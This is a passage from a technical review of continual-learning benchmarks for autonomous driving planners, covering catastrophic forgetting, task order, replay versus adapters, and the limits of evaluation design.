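For Diffusion Planner with adapters alone, the "stationary" group caused most of the performance loss. In the forward order, where this group came last, it lowered the planner's closed-loop score by 0.47, to 0.318. When it came earlier, it raised open-loop error by about as much as when it came last, but the next update reversed most of the increase.

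Li and colleagues also ran a third order, in which "stationary" came fourth. The table shows how much training on this group increased the error on the other six, and how far replay was ahead of adapters alone at the end:

| Position of "stationary" | Increase in open-loop error, adapters alone | Final closed-loop lead of replay |
|---|---|---|
| Last, first seed | 8.22 m | 0.510 |
| Last, second seed | 7.86 m | 0.460 |
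| First | 9.32 m | 0.011 |
| Fourth | 9.90 m | 0.046 |

Replay had a huge advantage in the forward order but almost none in the reverse order, so testing only one order would be misleading. When the group came first, there were no earlier groups to replay, so replay could not help. When it came fourth, replay prevented the collapse, but the final score hardly reflected this because adapters alone had recovered by then.

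The group's size does not fully explain the damage. When every group was cut to 10,000 scenes, training on "stationary" still increased the error on the other groups by 3.94 metres, far more than training on any other group did. Only 4% of its training scenes are labelled "stationary in traffic", so the name does not explain the damage either. Li and colleagues say the collapse could be a side effect of not averaging the weights during updates, but they did not test this.

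The choice between final and average scores matters for the same reason. These are Diffusion Planner's closed-loop scores in the forward order with the first seed:

| Method | Final | Average after each of the seven groups | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.673 | 0.538 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 0.726 | 0.318 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 0.807 | 0.764 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.775 |

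Full fine-tuning has a higher final score than adapters alone but a lower average, because the adapters did well until the last group. The evidence for the lower average is borderline. With PlanTF, replay's final score was 0.076 higher than that of adapters alone, a difference too small to detect with 56 scenarios. Its average was 0.068 higher, but this difference was detectable because the average combines seven tests.

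A company that releases every update should look at the worst score, since customers would drive with the worst version until the next release. If it releases only the last version, the final score is more relevant, but it should still test several orders because it can't choose the order in which new road conditions appear.

Changing the order affected the results much more than changing the seed. Li and colleagues ranked the four methods on nine measures and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Between the two seeds, tau averaged 0.95 for PlanTF and 0.84 for Diffusion Planner. Between forward and reverse order, it averaged 0.41 and −0.03. Of the 83 comparisons they checked in which one method might reliably beat another, only nine held for both seeds and in reverse order.

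### Limits of the design

The 56 main scenarios come from a narrow sample. With the eight high-speed scenarios, the panel has 64, of which 28 were recorded on a single day in July 2021. Results for each group are based on only eight scenarios. The larger panel helps, but it includes the original scenarios and comes from the same development data, which Li and colleagues also used when designing the benchmark. They did not reserve a separate test set for the final evaluation.

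Li and colleagues sorted existing recordings into groups rather than by date, so the sequence does not show how traffic or roads changed after a planner went into service. TabReD's split by date is closer to that situation, though TabReD does not update its models in stages. A company's new data would also probably mix many kinds of scene, and the joint training results suggest that mixing does less harm than training on one group at a time.

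Drawing conclusions about particular driving skills from the group names is risky because the names do not always match the scenes. About 93% of the training scenes for following a lead vehicle have no lead vehicle. The pick-up and drop-off group trains only on car parks, while its test scenes mostly show pick-up and drop-off areas. A planner may score low on that group because car-park driving does not transfer to those areas, even if it learned the training scenes well.

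Both deployed checkpoints are research models, not planners taken from cars in service. Li and colleagues trained the PlanTF checkpoint on only three groups, and it is a fairly weak planner, so a large part of the evidence concerns updates to a model that no company would release. Diffusion Planner's published weights are a stronger starting point.

The update methods may have been at a disadvantage too. None of them stored the deployed checkpoint's training data. A company usually has that data and could mix it into every update, which might prevent some of the early loss. Li and colleagues also kept the last version from each stage of training, without using validation data to choose a better one. Their results are good evidence against assuming that new data will improve a planner, but they do not show that a more careful update would fail.

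### Other tests of models that keep learning to drive

Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive*, trained a planner called ∞-Driver on camera images from ten cities in turn. Except for some initial data from Boston, the images had no labels, so an ensemble of five models estimated how the car had moved. The program stored the images on which the five models disagreed most and replayed them later. After the last city, ∞-Driver's average open-loop error was 0.66 metres, compared with 0.76 metres for the best competing method with the same memory of 3,000 images.

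The *Supplementary Material for Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive* also reports a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, which can reveal collisions and traffic violations that open-loop error may miss. ∞-Driver had a driving score of 0.47, compared with 0.41 for the same competitor. These were separately trained models, so the results do not show whether the two kinds of test agree about a given planner. Both tests compare ∞-Driver with other methods, not with a version already in service.

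*Deconfounded Lifelong Learning for Autonomous Driving via Dynamic Knowledge Spaces* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) taught a model called DeLL five skills in turn, starting with emergency braking and ending with giving way. DeLL turns camera and laser data into a path, and it groups similar scenes and manoeuvres for later use. In CARLA its final driving score was 69.0 out of 100, against 60.9 for the baseline. An older method that reserves part of the network for each skill averaged 74.5 over all five stages, against 74.7 for DeLL, but took twice as long to train.

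The order of the skills mattered here too. When DeLL learned them in reverse, its final score rose to 76.7. Du and colleagues report that its forgetting ratio, which is CLAD-D's forgetting rate applied to success rates, changed from 34% to −73%. That would mean earlier skills had improved greatly, but the −73% appears to be a mistake. Comparing each skill's final success rate with its rate at the stage where the original order would have taught it gives exactly that figure. The formula requires the rate from just after DeLL learned each skill, and with those rates the published results give 23%. DeLL therefore still forgot when the skills were taught in reverse, though less than in the original order.

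Du and colleagues also use "backward transfer" to mean the average success rate on skills learned earlier, not the change in that rate, so their value of 79.6 can't be compared with BWT in ContinualDrive or CLAD.

Researchers have also found hidden failures in motion forecasting. Li and colleagues cite work on trajectory prediction that counts the individual cases on which a model gets worse, because its average error can still look stable. Others have begun to study forgetting in vision-language models fine-tuned for driving. Earlier work on language models in general found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less.

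Some planners do improve after updates in nuPlan's simulator. *Learning from Mistakes* corrects a planner using the errors it makes there. After five rounds of updates, the planner ranked second on a broad set of scenarios, so correcting its mistakes had not ruined its general driving. But that ranking compares it with other planners, and a company would also need to compare it with the version before the updates.

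*LiloDriver* makes that comparison. Its planner uses a language model and a growing memory of driving situations, while the network that interprets each scene stays unchanged. On difficult nuPlan scenarios, adding to the memory raised its closed-loop score from 69.9 to 73.1 out of 100. This suggests that the losses in ContinualDrive are avoidable, and that updating a planner's memory may be safer than retraining it on more recordings. The average score does not show whether the improved planner fails any scenarios that the original passed.
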